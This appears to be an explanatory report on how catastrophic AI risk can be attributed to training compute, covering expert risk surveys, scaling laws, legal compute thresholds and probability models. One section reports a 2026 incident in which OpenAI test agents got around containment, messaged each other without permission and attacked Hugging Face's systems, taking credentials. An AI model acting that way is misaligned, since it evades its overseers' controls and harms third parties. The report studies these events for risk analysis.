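# Attributing Marginal Responsibility for Catastrophic Risk from AI Training Compute

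## What is being attributed: training compute, catastrophic risk and responsibility

A few companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and each generation takes far more computing power than the last. Many AI researchers think training these models carries some chance of catastrophe, from mass deaths to a permanent loss of human control over the future. The risk comes from the industry as a whole, but companies make decisions separately, one training run at a time. Attributing the risk means working out how much of it is due to one company, one training run or a given increase in computing power.

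Suppose ten companies train AI models, and the chance of catastrophe is 5% if they all repeat last year's runs. One company now plans a run ten times larger than anyone else's, which would raise the chance to 6%. Its share of the risk could be 1 percentage point, because that is how much the larger run adds. It could also be 0.6 points, if the 6% is divided equally among the ten companies, or about 3.2 points, if it is divided by computing power, since the company would use 10 of the 19 units used in total. All three calculations are correct because a company's "share of the risk" is ambiguous, and most of the difficulty in this subject comes from ambiguities of this kind.

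### Training compute

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its internal numerical settings until its outputs fit the data. The work consists of simple arithmetic on decimal numbers, and engineers call each addition or multiplication a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model, not the number performed per second.

The largest known training run, which produced xAI's Grok 4, used roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that tracks AI development. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would need about 145 days to perform that many operations. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* records OpenAI's GPT-4 as the first model above 10²⁵ FLOP, and in one count Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above that level. Since 2020, the training compute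 of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six.

These numbers are partly guesswork. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* takes training compute from developers' publications where it can and estimates the rest. No public estimate exists for the closed models of 2026, so the real record is probably well above Grok 4's. If fivefold growth continued from Grok 4's release in July 2025, a frontier run (one that uses more compute than any run before it) would have reached about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by mid-2026. That figure is an extrapolation of the trend, not an estimate for any particular model.

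Training is also only one of the ways developers use their chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) divides the computing capacity of five leading developers among research, training and inference, which means running finished models for users. An account based on training compute alone omits research and inference. Legislators have nonetheless written training-compute thresholds that trigger regulatory duties into law, largely because compute can be counted.

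### Catastrophic risk, and how far the estimates differ

Safety engineers define risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) adopts this definition for AI from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for writers of safety standards. A catastrophic risk is then the probability of an extremely severe harm, though there is no agreed threshold for how severe the harm must be.

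The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a standing panel of AI experts, defines a catastrophe in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asks about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A plague that killed a fifth of humanity and then ended would count only under the institute's definition, while permanent rule by machines would count only under AI Impacts' wording if everyone survived. According to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, the MIT AI Risk Initiative sets a much lower threshold of more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses.

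Several recent surveys give figures for such outcomes. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, gives the distribution of answers to the general question in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* announces the next round, which dates from December 2024. Its figures here come from a press account, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

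| Who answered | Outcome | Period or condition | Probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | Kauk |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No date | Median 10%, mean 18.3% | Portfolio |
| AI experts, May–June 2026 | Over 10% of people dead within five years | By 2100, slow AI progress | Median 2% | Forecasting Research Institute |
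| AI experts, May–June 2026 | Over 10% of people dead within five years | By 2100, rapid AI progress | Median 10% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| AI experts, May–June 2026 | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | By 2050 | Median 62% | Forecasting Research Institute |

The medians don't show most of the disagreement. Of the 1,321 researchers who answered the general question in 2023, the middle 90% gave answers ranging from 0% to 70%. The mean was three times the median because a minority gave very high numbers. If a company is held responsible for a fixed fraction of the total risk, using the mean instead of the median triples the risk attributed to it.

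Wording accounts for some of the spread, though probably not most of it. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports a median of 5% in 2023 for three of its four versions of the question and 10% for the other. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the version, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Selection may matter more. In the 2024 round, only about 10% of the researchers AI Impacts invited replied, and staff of the leading companies are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less at the conferences and journals AI Impacts drew its list from.

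Some people inside those companies give higher figures. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%, as the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported. He meant this as a personal view about future systems and called the risk from current models low, according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) includes higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gave a figure of about 50% with no time horizon, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These figures can't be averaged because their time horizons differ and Williams's is conditional.

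Other specialists doubt that such numbers mean much. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. Eric Xing, who holds doctorates in microbiology and computer science, argues in the same article that designing a lethal virus is far from making one that works, since a single misplaced step ruins the result. More surveys would have difficulty answering Khlaaf's objection, because nobody will ever be able to score a forecast of human extinction. Forecasts of smaller harms can be checked, which is one reason to value the institute's question about 50 deaths or $100 billion. Polling language models doesn't solve the problem either. Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 of them, and the middle 90% answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, but Kauk thinks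 they are probably repeating published polls.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. Some of the risks it covers have already caused documented harm. Others, including catastrophes of the size discussed here, remain uncertain but could be severe.

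Estimates of a company's risk in percentage points therefore vary as widely as estimates of the total risk. Estimates of its fraction of the total are somewhat less sensitive to this disagreement. Two people who put the total at 1% and 50% could still agree that one training run accounts for a sixth of it, provided they agree on how the risk arises, but they will often disagree about that too.

### Difference, share and blame

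A smaller case helps distinguish the different things people mean by responsibility. Suppose a catastrophe requires both an AI model from company A that can design a pathogen and an automated laboratory from company B that can make it. If both exist, the chance of catastrophe is 4%.

Removing company A alone would lower the risk by 4 points, as would removing company B alone. These two differences add up to 8 points, twice the actual risk. They can exceed the total because each is measured against a different hypothetical world. Estimating them requires a forecast of what everyone else would do. If a rival would have released a similar model a month after A, then the difference A makes shrinks to the risk added by having the model a month earlier.

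The shares assigned to each company must add up to the total of 4 points, because an insurer or a tax authority wants to collect the whole amount once. Even the natural-looking split of two points each depends on a rule as well as the facts. The rule could divide the total in proportion to compute or revenue, or by the Shapley value, which averages what each contributor adds over every order in which the contributors could have joined.

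Blame depends on what a contributor knew or should have known, how much care it took and what else it could have done. Suppose B sold its laboratory to hospitals after proper checks and had no reason to foresee the misuse, while A released the model despite test results that showed the danger. Their differences are equal, and so are their shares under an even split, but few people would blame them equally. A company can also be to blame when its difference is zero, for example if it takes a reckless gamble that happens to add nothing to the risk.

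The three questions are easy to confuse in arguments about racing. Financial Express reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, worries that a company may hesitate to slow down because a rival could continue. A company that reasons this way is claiming that its own restraint would make little difference. That may be true, but it does not establish that the company's share is small or settle whether the company acts wrongly by carrying on.

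### Expected harm

Most contributions to catastrophic risk will turn out to have changed nothing, since the catastrophe will either not happen or happen regardless. To compare them at all, analysts weight each possible harm by its probability and add up the results. The sum is the expected harm:

expected harm = (probability of outcome 1 × harm in outcome 1) + (probability of outcome 2 × harm in outcome 2) + …

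In the case of the ten companies, suppose a catastrophe would kill 830 million people, a tenth of the world's population of about 8.3 billion, and the only other possible outcome is no harm. The larger run raises the chance of catastrophe from 5% to 6%, so expected deaths rise by 8.3 million, from 41.5 million to 49.8 million. But the run doesn't kill 8.3 million people in any possible future. On the simplest reading, it makes no difference in 99 futures out of 100 and causes 830 million deaths in the remaining one.

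The result is only as accurate as its inputs. If the catastrophe were extinction, the same percentage point of risk would mean 83 million expected deaths, not counting people who would have been born later. Multiplying also treats a 1% chance of 830 million deaths as equal to the certain loss of 8.3 million lives, which some philosophers dispute.

### Absolute risk, marginal risk and the baseline

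Absolute risk is the total probability of catastrophe that a model or industry adds compared with a world without it. For the ten companies with the larger run, it is 6%.

Marginal risk is the difference in risk between a situation and a stated baseline. The larger run has a marginal risk of 1 percentage point over a repeat of last year's runs.

A baseline is the situation we compare a contribution with, such as a world without AI, last year's models or a competitor's model. Changing the baseline changes the marginal risk, even if the model stays the same.

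The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10% if progress to 2030 is rapid and 2% if it is slow. With slow progress as the baseline, the marginal risk of rapid progress is about 8 percentage points. However, the difference between the two medians need not match the median of the differences that individual experts would give. Slowing down would also not necessarily reduce the risk by 8 points, because a world with rapid progress may differ from a slow one in its politics or level of competition.

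Analysts do not agree on one baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from a world without large language models, which it reconstructs from historical frequencies, case studies and expert review, and then estimates how much risk the models add. This suits cybercrime, which existed before the models did. The method has no baseline for loss of control over an AI system, but it seems reasonable to treat the earlier risk as zero, which makes marginal and absolute risk the same. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which deals with models that anyone can download, instead compares a release with existing tools and proprietary models. By that comparison, a model that only replicates cheap and accessible capabilities adds very little risk, though it could add a great deal compared with a world without language models.

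Ziosi and colleagues warn that absolute risk can rise unnoticed when people focus on marginal risk. If ten releases each add half a point to the risk left by the previous one, the total rises by five points, even though each increase looks small. The warning matters in practice because some developers' safety policies now refer to marginal risk.

All of these quantities describe only harm, which is a choice. The general risk-management standard ISO 31000 defines risk broadly enough to include opportunities, while the safety guide that Ziosi and colleagues follow covers only harm. Bengio and colleagues point to useful applications of AI in healthcare, scientific research and education, and any decision about whether a training run should go ahead has to weigh such benefits against the risk. Researchers disagree about how fast AI should develop. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey round, where the median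 estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment was 10%, Portfolio reports that 34% of respondents would be most optimistic if AI developed faster over the next five years, 29% preferred the current pace, and 34% wanted it slower.

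## How well training compute tracks risk

In the ten-company case, dividing the 6% risk in proportion to computing power assigned about 3.2 percentage points to the company whose run was ten times larger than anyone else's. That method assumes that ten times the compute carries ten times the risk. Nobody has measured how compute relates to catastrophe, since no AI catastrophe has happened. Researchers have measured some of the steps between the two, but there is less evidence about the steps closer to harm.

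### From operations to harm

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, describe a chain of three correlations. Training compute correlates with loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts data such as the next word of a text. Loss correlates with capability, what the model can do, and capability correlates with risk. The last link combines two steps, from capability to hazard and from hazard to harm. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a model that can break into a hospital's computers. Harm is the damage that follows if someone uses the model that way or the model does it unprompted.

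Developers can calculate compute from a model's design and the amount of training data, even before training starts, and they can measure loss precisely. They measure capability with benchmarks, standard sets of questions or tasks that cover only part of what a model can do. Tests for hazards are harder to interpret, because a model that fails a dangerous task may succeed with better tools or more time. Harm depends heavily on conditions outside the model. Heim and Koessler list the number, skill and willingness of people who would misuse it, the balance between attack and defence, and how well institutions handle emergencies. If these conditions change, the same model could become more dangerous with no change in its training compute.

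Since none of the correlations is perfect, Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

### Why capability rises with the logarithm of compute

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, for how loss falls as compute grows. A common form is:

loss = L₀ + a × C⁻ᵇ

Here C is training compute, L₀ is the loss that no amount of compute would remove, and a and b are constants. If b is 0.05, for illustration, a tenfold increase in compute cuts the removable part of the loss by about 11%. The cut is the same whether compute rises from 10²² to 10²³ FLOP or from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷, although the second increase takes ten thousand times as many operations. Equal percentage cuts therefore require multiplying compute by the same factor, which is what rising with the logarithm of compute means. Scaling laws summarise past training runs and are not guaranteed to hold for future ones.

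Capability seems to follow a similar pattern. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks into a single scale. Their method gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and fits an S-shaped curve to the scores. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and its score approaches 0% or 100% as the gap widens. They then compared capability with compute in three families of Meta's LLaMA models, using this equation:

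capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

The constant k is the return to compute, and b represents the quality of the algorithms and data (a different b from the one in the scaling law). The average k was 0.168, so a tenfold increase in compute adds about 0.39 units. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 units apart on this scale, so that increase alone would cover a little over a third of the gap. The estimate comes from only twelve models, and k ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 across model families.

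Whether capability grows logarithmically with compute also depends on how capability is measured. Ho and colleagues found that a model's score on their scale predicts its time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a person needs. The horizon grows exponentially with the score. Together, their two equations imply that a tenfold increase in compute raises the score by 0.39 units, which may look modest, but makes the horizon about four times longer.

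The Epoch Capabilities Index, which applies the method of Ho and colleagues to newer models, shows the pattern over time. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen roughly linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024, while frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year over a longer period. This is consistent with scores rising with the logarithm of compute, since each fivefold increase would then add the same number of points. Taken at face value, these figures would mean 20 points for every tenfold increase in compute.

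That figure is almost certainly too high, because algorithms improved at the same time. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a fixed capability falls about sixfold a year. On their scale, better algorithms add about 0.3 units a year with compute held fixed, and fivefold growth in compute would add 0.27. The whole frontier advances by 0.55 units a year, so compute accounts for about half of the annual gain on the central estimates. The true fraction could be quite different, because the estimated fall in required compute across the three families ranges from none to fiftyfold a year.

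*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* combines the gains from more compute and better methods into "effective" compute, the amount of raw compute that would have produced the same gain with the old methods. The 2025 paper estimates that effective compute grows more than tenfold a year for pre-training, the initial large run on general data, and by the equivalent of more than thirtyfold a year when later enhancements are included. Effective compute would be a better measure of capability than FLOP, but it can't be measured directly from the hardware.

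### Three possible curves

Risk need not grow logarithmically with compute, even if capability does. Suppose a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP carries a 1% chance of catastrophe and a run of 10²⁷ FLOP carries 2%. At least three curves fit both figures. On a straight line, every extra FLOP adds the same risk. On a logarithmic curve, every doubling of compute adds the same risk. On a step function, risk stays at 1% until compute reaches a danger threshold, assumed here to be 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, then jumps to 2%. The table shows how many percentage points of risk an extra 10²⁶ FLOP would add.

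| Run before the addition | Straight line | Logarithm | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 0.11 | 0.09 | 1 |
| 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0 |

If the straight line is right, each additional FLOP adds the same risk, whoever adds it. Even then, dividing the total risk in proportion to compute is correct only if the line starts from zero, which this one doesn't. If the logarithm is right, the same addition raises risk six or seven times more in the smallest run than in the largest. If risk instead rises in a single step, the addition that crosses the step causes the whole increase and the others add no risk. Nobody knows where such a step would be, so estimating the effect of an addition requires a probability for each possible location.

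Research on capability gives some hints about which curve is more realistic. For a single dangerous task, the S-shaped curve of Ho and colleagues suggests a smoothed step, where success starts close to zero, climbs quickly, then levels off. Across many tasks of different difficulty, these steps would blur into a gradual rise. If risk grows in proportion to the length of task a model can complete, it rises faster than the logarithm of compute but more slowly than compute itself. Heim and Koessler add that some apparent jumps come from coarse tests that give no credit for almost correct answers. The straight line, which a proportional split depends on, has the least support of the three.

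### The dispute of 2024 and the evidence since

In 2024 the European Union had just written a compute threshold into law, and the United States had one in an executive order. Heim and Koessler defended this use of compute because it is easy to calculate, companies know it before training begins, and outsiders such as cloud providers can verify it without seeing trade secrets. Because of scaling laws, a developer can't easily reduce compute without making the model worse. Compute also rises with cost, so a threshold spares small firms. They estimated the computing cost at about $7 million for a run of 10²⁵ operations and $70 million for one of 10²⁶.

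However, they proposed a limited role for compute, as an initial filter that selects models for closer examination. Tests of what those models can do would then determine most of the safeguards.

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, thought even this was too optimistic. She noted that small models can beat much larger ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), beat Falcon 180B, with 180 billion, because of better data and training methods. Training compute also leaves out inference, and a model that uses more operations to produce an answer may be more capable. No government had explained why its threshold should be 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations, and Hooker doubted that anyone could predict which abilities would appear at which scale. She proposed a threshold that moves each year with the distribution of new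 models, together with an index of several measures.

Epoch AI's current index supports her example, with 116.3 points for Llama 3-8B and 111.7 for Falcon-180B. But a small model trained on a lot of data can use more training compute than its parameter count suggests, so comparisons of parameter counts exaggerate how badly compute performs.

GPT-5 is a better test. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI very likely used less compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor. It attributes this to OpenAI's focus on post-training, the further training that follows the initial run, and its use of a smaller model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP for pre-training if it had followed the earlier trend, in which each generation was about a hundred times larger than the last. GPT-5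 scores 150.0 on Epoch AI's index, and GPT-4.5 scores 137.6. Assigning risk in proportion to training FLOP would therefore attribute more of it to GPT-4.5, the weaker model.

In late 2024 developers began releasing reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a one-off jump in performance with these models, then progress two to three times faster than before on three of four measures and no acceleration on the fourth. Developers were also using more inference compute and more reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training with rewards, so the effect of each change is hard to isolate.

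These developments weaken Heim and Koessler's recommendation that regulators count only pre-training compute. They recommended this partly because fine-tuning usually took around 1% as much compute as pre-training and, with one exception, no more than about 14%. That was reasonable in 2024, but once a company shifts its effort to post-training, a count of pre-training alone misses much of what makes the model capable.

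Their broader case has held up better. A compute filter fails when a dangerous model falls below its threshold, and GPT-5's lower compute doesn't show that this happened. Hooker seems to have been right that compute ranks models poorly once training methods change. This is a bigger problem for attribution than for filtering, because a filter only has to separate large runs from small ones, while dividing up risk requires getting the proportions right.

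### How efficiency spreads a capability

Better algorithms also change who can build a dangerous model. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain that better chips lower the price of operations, while better algorithms increase the performance achieved with those operations. Over time, a given level of performance therefore costs less, which they call the access effect, and a given budget buys more performance, which they call the performance effect.

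If algorithms became six times more efficient each year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ next year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ the year after, within reach of many more developers. The company that reached that capability first would stay ahead if it kept using 10²⁶ FLOP, because by then it would get results that would take 3.6 × 10²⁷ today.

According to Pilz and colleagues, dangerous capabilities will probably appear first at the largest developers and spread later. The delay gives others time to prepare, for instance by using the leading models to find and fix software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. This may not work in biology, where attack could remain easier than defence even for someone with the better model. Smaller developers can also catch up completely where performance has a ceiling, and a company that publishes its model's parameters removes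 the delay for everyone.

Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* predicts that frontier capabilities will be widely available less than a year after they first appear, through open models that run on a personal computer. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a 20-billion-parameter model released in August 2025, scores 136.8, within a point of GPT-4.5, which came out less than six months earlier. The scores have a large margin of error, and similar scores on an index of general capability don't establish that the two models are equally hazardous.

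If a small training run reproduces a hazard that first appeared in a large one, counting FLOP makes the small run's contribution to risk look negligible. Yet the small run may be the more dangerous of the two if its developer has weaker security. It also might never have succeeded without methods that the large run's developer discovered and published.

### Harm before release

Until recently, discussions of AI risk often focused on what happens once the public can use a model. Harm can also occur during training or internal testing. The two periods can be combined in one equation:

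risk of a run = P(harm before release) + P(no harm before release) × P(release) × P(harm after release)

The last two probabilities assume that the earlier stages have gone safely. If the chance of harm is 0.2% before release and 1% after it, and the company releases half of its models, the total is about 0.7%. Canceling the release removes 0.5 percentage points but leaves the 0.2 that the company has already risked.

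An incident in July 2026 shows that the first term isn't zero. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models got around these controls and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The main model was an internal research system that OpenAI never intended to release. In May, agents (copies of a model working through tasks on their own) had already left one another messages and gained unintended internet access during training.

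The attack on Hugging Face peaked between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI didn't discover its own role until 20 July (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The independent research organisations METR and Redwood Research identified about 1,200 agents that had exchanged messages without permission, about 700 of which joined the attack. The agents obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. The attack was nowhere near a catastrophe, and it is little evidence of how likely one is.

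Training compute explains only part of the incident. OpenAI describes the internal model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released to the public the same month. But the agents in the tests had weaker safeguards than the public product, and those that drove the incident used very large amounts of reasoning. They also pooled computing power by sharing messages across tests that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. A count of training operations would not include any of these conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol agents took part too, so the internal model's training can't be the whole explanation.

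OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about timing, acknowledging that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with their capabilities. The company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It also expanded its monitoring, which uses compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute it monitors. OpenAI tightened internal controls on Astra, a separate model not involved in the incident, before release because early tests could not rule out a critical level of cyberattack capability.

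### What the law counts

Legislators had to choose a number despite all this, and a regulatory threshold is not an estimate of how much training compute makes catastrophe possible. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. As Heim and Koessler explain, the developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

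In the United States, Executive Order 14110 set a figure of 10²⁶ operations in 2023. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, enacted that September, and New York's RAISE Act both use the same figure to define a frontier model. Grok 4 was trained with roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about fifty times the European figure and five times the American one.

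Recital 111, in the explanatory text of the AI Act, counts compute used for activities meant to improve a model before deployment, including pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training material produced by another model). California's definition includes the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. Both definitions are broader than the one Heim and Koessler recommended, which counts only pre-training. The shift towards post-training has made the broader approach look better.

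Neither count includes the compute used to run a finished model. The recital's list also omits experiments that only inform a model's design, although most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, according to media reports summarised by Epoch AI. The laws also differ on internal use. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so its threshold may not cover a system like the one behind the July attack. California requires large developers to send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

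Counting the compute from every training stage prevents the simplest way of avoiding a threshold, which is to split one model's training into parts. A company that trains a model with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, stops, and later trains it with another 6 × 10²⁴ has used 1.2 × 10²⁵ and passes the European threshold of 10²⁵. Ten separate models at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP each all stay below it, though together they use nine times that amount. The ten models are safer than a single model of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP if risk jumps somewhere between the two sizes, but if risk is proportional to compute, they carry the same total risk as the large model, as long as their risks simply add up.

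Splitting the work between companies raises a different problem. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties for the new version if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. That limit is 10²⁵ FLOP for a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and about 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP for one trained with as much compute as Grok 4. In the second case, a company could use sixteen times the compute that triggers the presumption for a new model and still not count as the provider.

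This makes more sense if capability grows with the logarithm of compute. On the average slope that Ho and colleagues found, adding a third to a model's compute raises its capability by about 0.05 units however much compute it started with, or roughly a twentieth of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. However, that slope describes whole training runs, and a modification can achieve much more per FLOP. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training enhancements can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Modifications can also accumulate. If three companies in turn each used 30% of the original compute to improve the same model, they would nearly double its total compute without any of them passing the one-third mark.

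## Expected risk when the dangerous amount of compute is unknown

Before a training run starts, anyone can calculate how much risk it would add by assigning a probability to each amount of compute where the danger threshold might be, even though nobody knows where the threshold is or whether there is one.

### The risk of the next run

Let F(c) be the probability that the danger threshold lies at or below c FLOP. If there may be no threshold at all, F levels off somewhere below 100%. Suppose the largest run so far used c₀ FLOP and no catastrophe followed. In the simplest model, crossing the threshold causes a catastrophe at once and without fail, so the threshold can't be at or below c₀. Everything that remains possible had a combined probability of 1 − F(c₀) at the outset. A new run of c FLOP causes a catastrophe if the threshold lies between c₀ and c, which had a probability of F(c) − F(c₀).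 Dividing this by the probability that remains gives the risk of the new run:

added risk = (F(c) − F(c₀)) / (1 − F(c₀))

If F is 10% at the current record and 19% at the size of the new run, the new run adds a risk of 9 ÷ 90, or 10%.

In this model, a run of c₀ FLOP or less adds no risk, because the world has already survived a run that large. All of the risk comes from frontier runs, so a company that matches a rival's record a month later has a marginal risk of zero.

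Dividing risk in proportion to compute works only if F rises in a straight line. The denominator is the same for every run that starts from the same record, so the added risk is proportional to the increase in F. A straight line corresponds to a uniform prior, meaning that before seeing the evidence, someone gives every interval of equal length in FLOP the same chance of containing the threshold. Even then, the risk is proportional to the amount by which a run exceeds the record, not to its total size. If the record is 10²⁷ FLOP, a run of 3 × 10²⁷ adds twice the risk of a run of 2 × 10²⁷, although it uses only one and a half times the compute.

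### Risk per doubling and risk per FLOP

Someone who doesn't even know the threshold's order of magnitude might prefer a log-uniform prior, which gives every doubling of compute the same chance of containing it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a threshold exists and, if it does, it lies between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ FLOP. This range spans four orders of magnitude, so each gets 5 percentage points. F is then 5% at 10²⁷ FLOP and 10% at 10²⁸.

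On a log scale, a doubling covers about 30% of a factor of ten, or 1.5 points. Doubling from 10²⁷ therefore adds 1.5 ÷ 95, about 1.6%, and doubling from 10²⁸ adds 1.5 ÷ 90, about 1.7%. The risk per doubling is nearly constant, but the second doubling takes ten times as many extra FLOP, so the risk per FLOP falls almost tenfold.

After a safe run at 10²⁷ FLOP, the chance that a threshold still lies ahead falls from 20% to 15.8%, and after one at 10²⁸ it falls to 11.1%. The risk per doubling still rises slightly, because the number of doublings in which the threshold could lie shrinks faster than the chance that it exists.

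With a uniform prior over the same range, doubling from 10²⁷ FLOP adds a risk of only about 0.02%, and doubling from 10²⁸ adds about 0.2%. The risk per FLOP is constant, except that it rises slightly after each safe run. The figures start so low because nine tenths of the range, measured in FLOP, lies between 10²⁹ and 10³⁰. Choosing a uniform prior therefore amounts to confidently claiming that any threshold is probably far away, even though the choice may look neutral.

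### Single runs, total compute and repeated trials

Treating the largest single run as decisive makes sense for threats in which one model gains an ability that no earlier model had, such as escaping human control or designing a pathogen that specialists could not. If one model lacks such an ability, another model of the same size trained in the same way probably lacks it too.

The threshold could instead apply to all the compute the world has ever used for training. Then c₀ and c are the world's total before and after a run, and every FLOP counts toward the threshold. *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (Liski and Salanié, 2026) models climate change this way, treating the unknown safe budget for carbon dioxide as a threshold for cumulative emissions. AI has no equally clear physical equivalent. The closest candidates are gradual processes, such as institutions handing decisions to AI systems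 until people can no longer take them back, or dangerous know-how spreading a little further with each project. Training compute is a poor measure of either, since both depend more on how people use models than on how much compute was used to train them.

A third possibility is that each run is a separate trial with its own chance of disaster. If the chance is q per run, the risk from n runs is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, so every run adds risk, even if it repeats an earlier run of the same size. This case suits accidents and lapses. Training might by chance instil a harmful goal in one model but not in another trained the same way, a thief might copy a model, or a test environment might fail to contain one. OpenAI's July 2026 incident fits this case best, because it depended heavily on weak safeguards and the test conditions.

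The table compares the three models, assuming the record is 10²⁷ FLOP and the world's total is 10²⁸ FLOP. Both threshold models use the log-uniform prior above. Each separate trial carries a 0.2% risk, whatever its size.

| What matters | One more run of 10²⁷ FLOP | Two more runs of 10²⁷ FLOP | One run of 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest single run | 0 | 0 | 1.6% |
| World's total compute | 0.23% | 0.44% | 0.44% |
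| Number of trials | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

Merging two ordinary runs into one large run creates risk in the first row, makes no difference in the second and halves the risk in the third. The models can apply together, since a record-breaking run also adds to the world's total and is another trial. Someone who attributes risk by compute alone implicitly assumes the second model, which is the least connected to the catastrophes people usually worry about.

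The single-run model's rule that a run below the record adds no risk holds only if algorithms don't improve. The danger presumably depends on what a model can do, so the threshold in FLOP falls as methods improve. Ho and colleagues estimate that efficiency improves sixfold a year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP next year would be equivalent to one of 6 × 10²⁷ with this year's methods. On the log-uniform prior, it would add a 4.1% risk while using no more compute than the current record. That is more than twice the risk added by doubling compute with unchanged methods.

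### What survival so far proves

The simplest model also assumes that harm follows as soon as someone crosses the threshold. But someone might steal an AI system and misuse it a year later, or a system might behave well until people give it more control. Someone may therefore have already crossed the threshold even if no catastrophe has happened yet.

Liski and Salanié's model includes such a delay. They compare the situation to a skater on thinning ice, who can still turn back after the first crack but before the ice breaks. In their model nobody can observe the crack, only the break. They call the probability that a catastrophe is already on its way the "legacy of the past". If a single jump to c₀ took place t years ago, and the delay follows an exponential distribution with an average of m years, their formula becomes:

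legacy = F(c₀) × e^(−t/m) / (1 − F(c₀) + F(c₀) × e^(−t/m))

With the log-uniform prior, a jump to 10²⁷ FLOP and an average delay of two years, the legacy is 5% immediately after the run, 3.1% after one year without a catastrophe and 0.7% after four. With an average delay of ten years, it would still be 4.5% after one such year.

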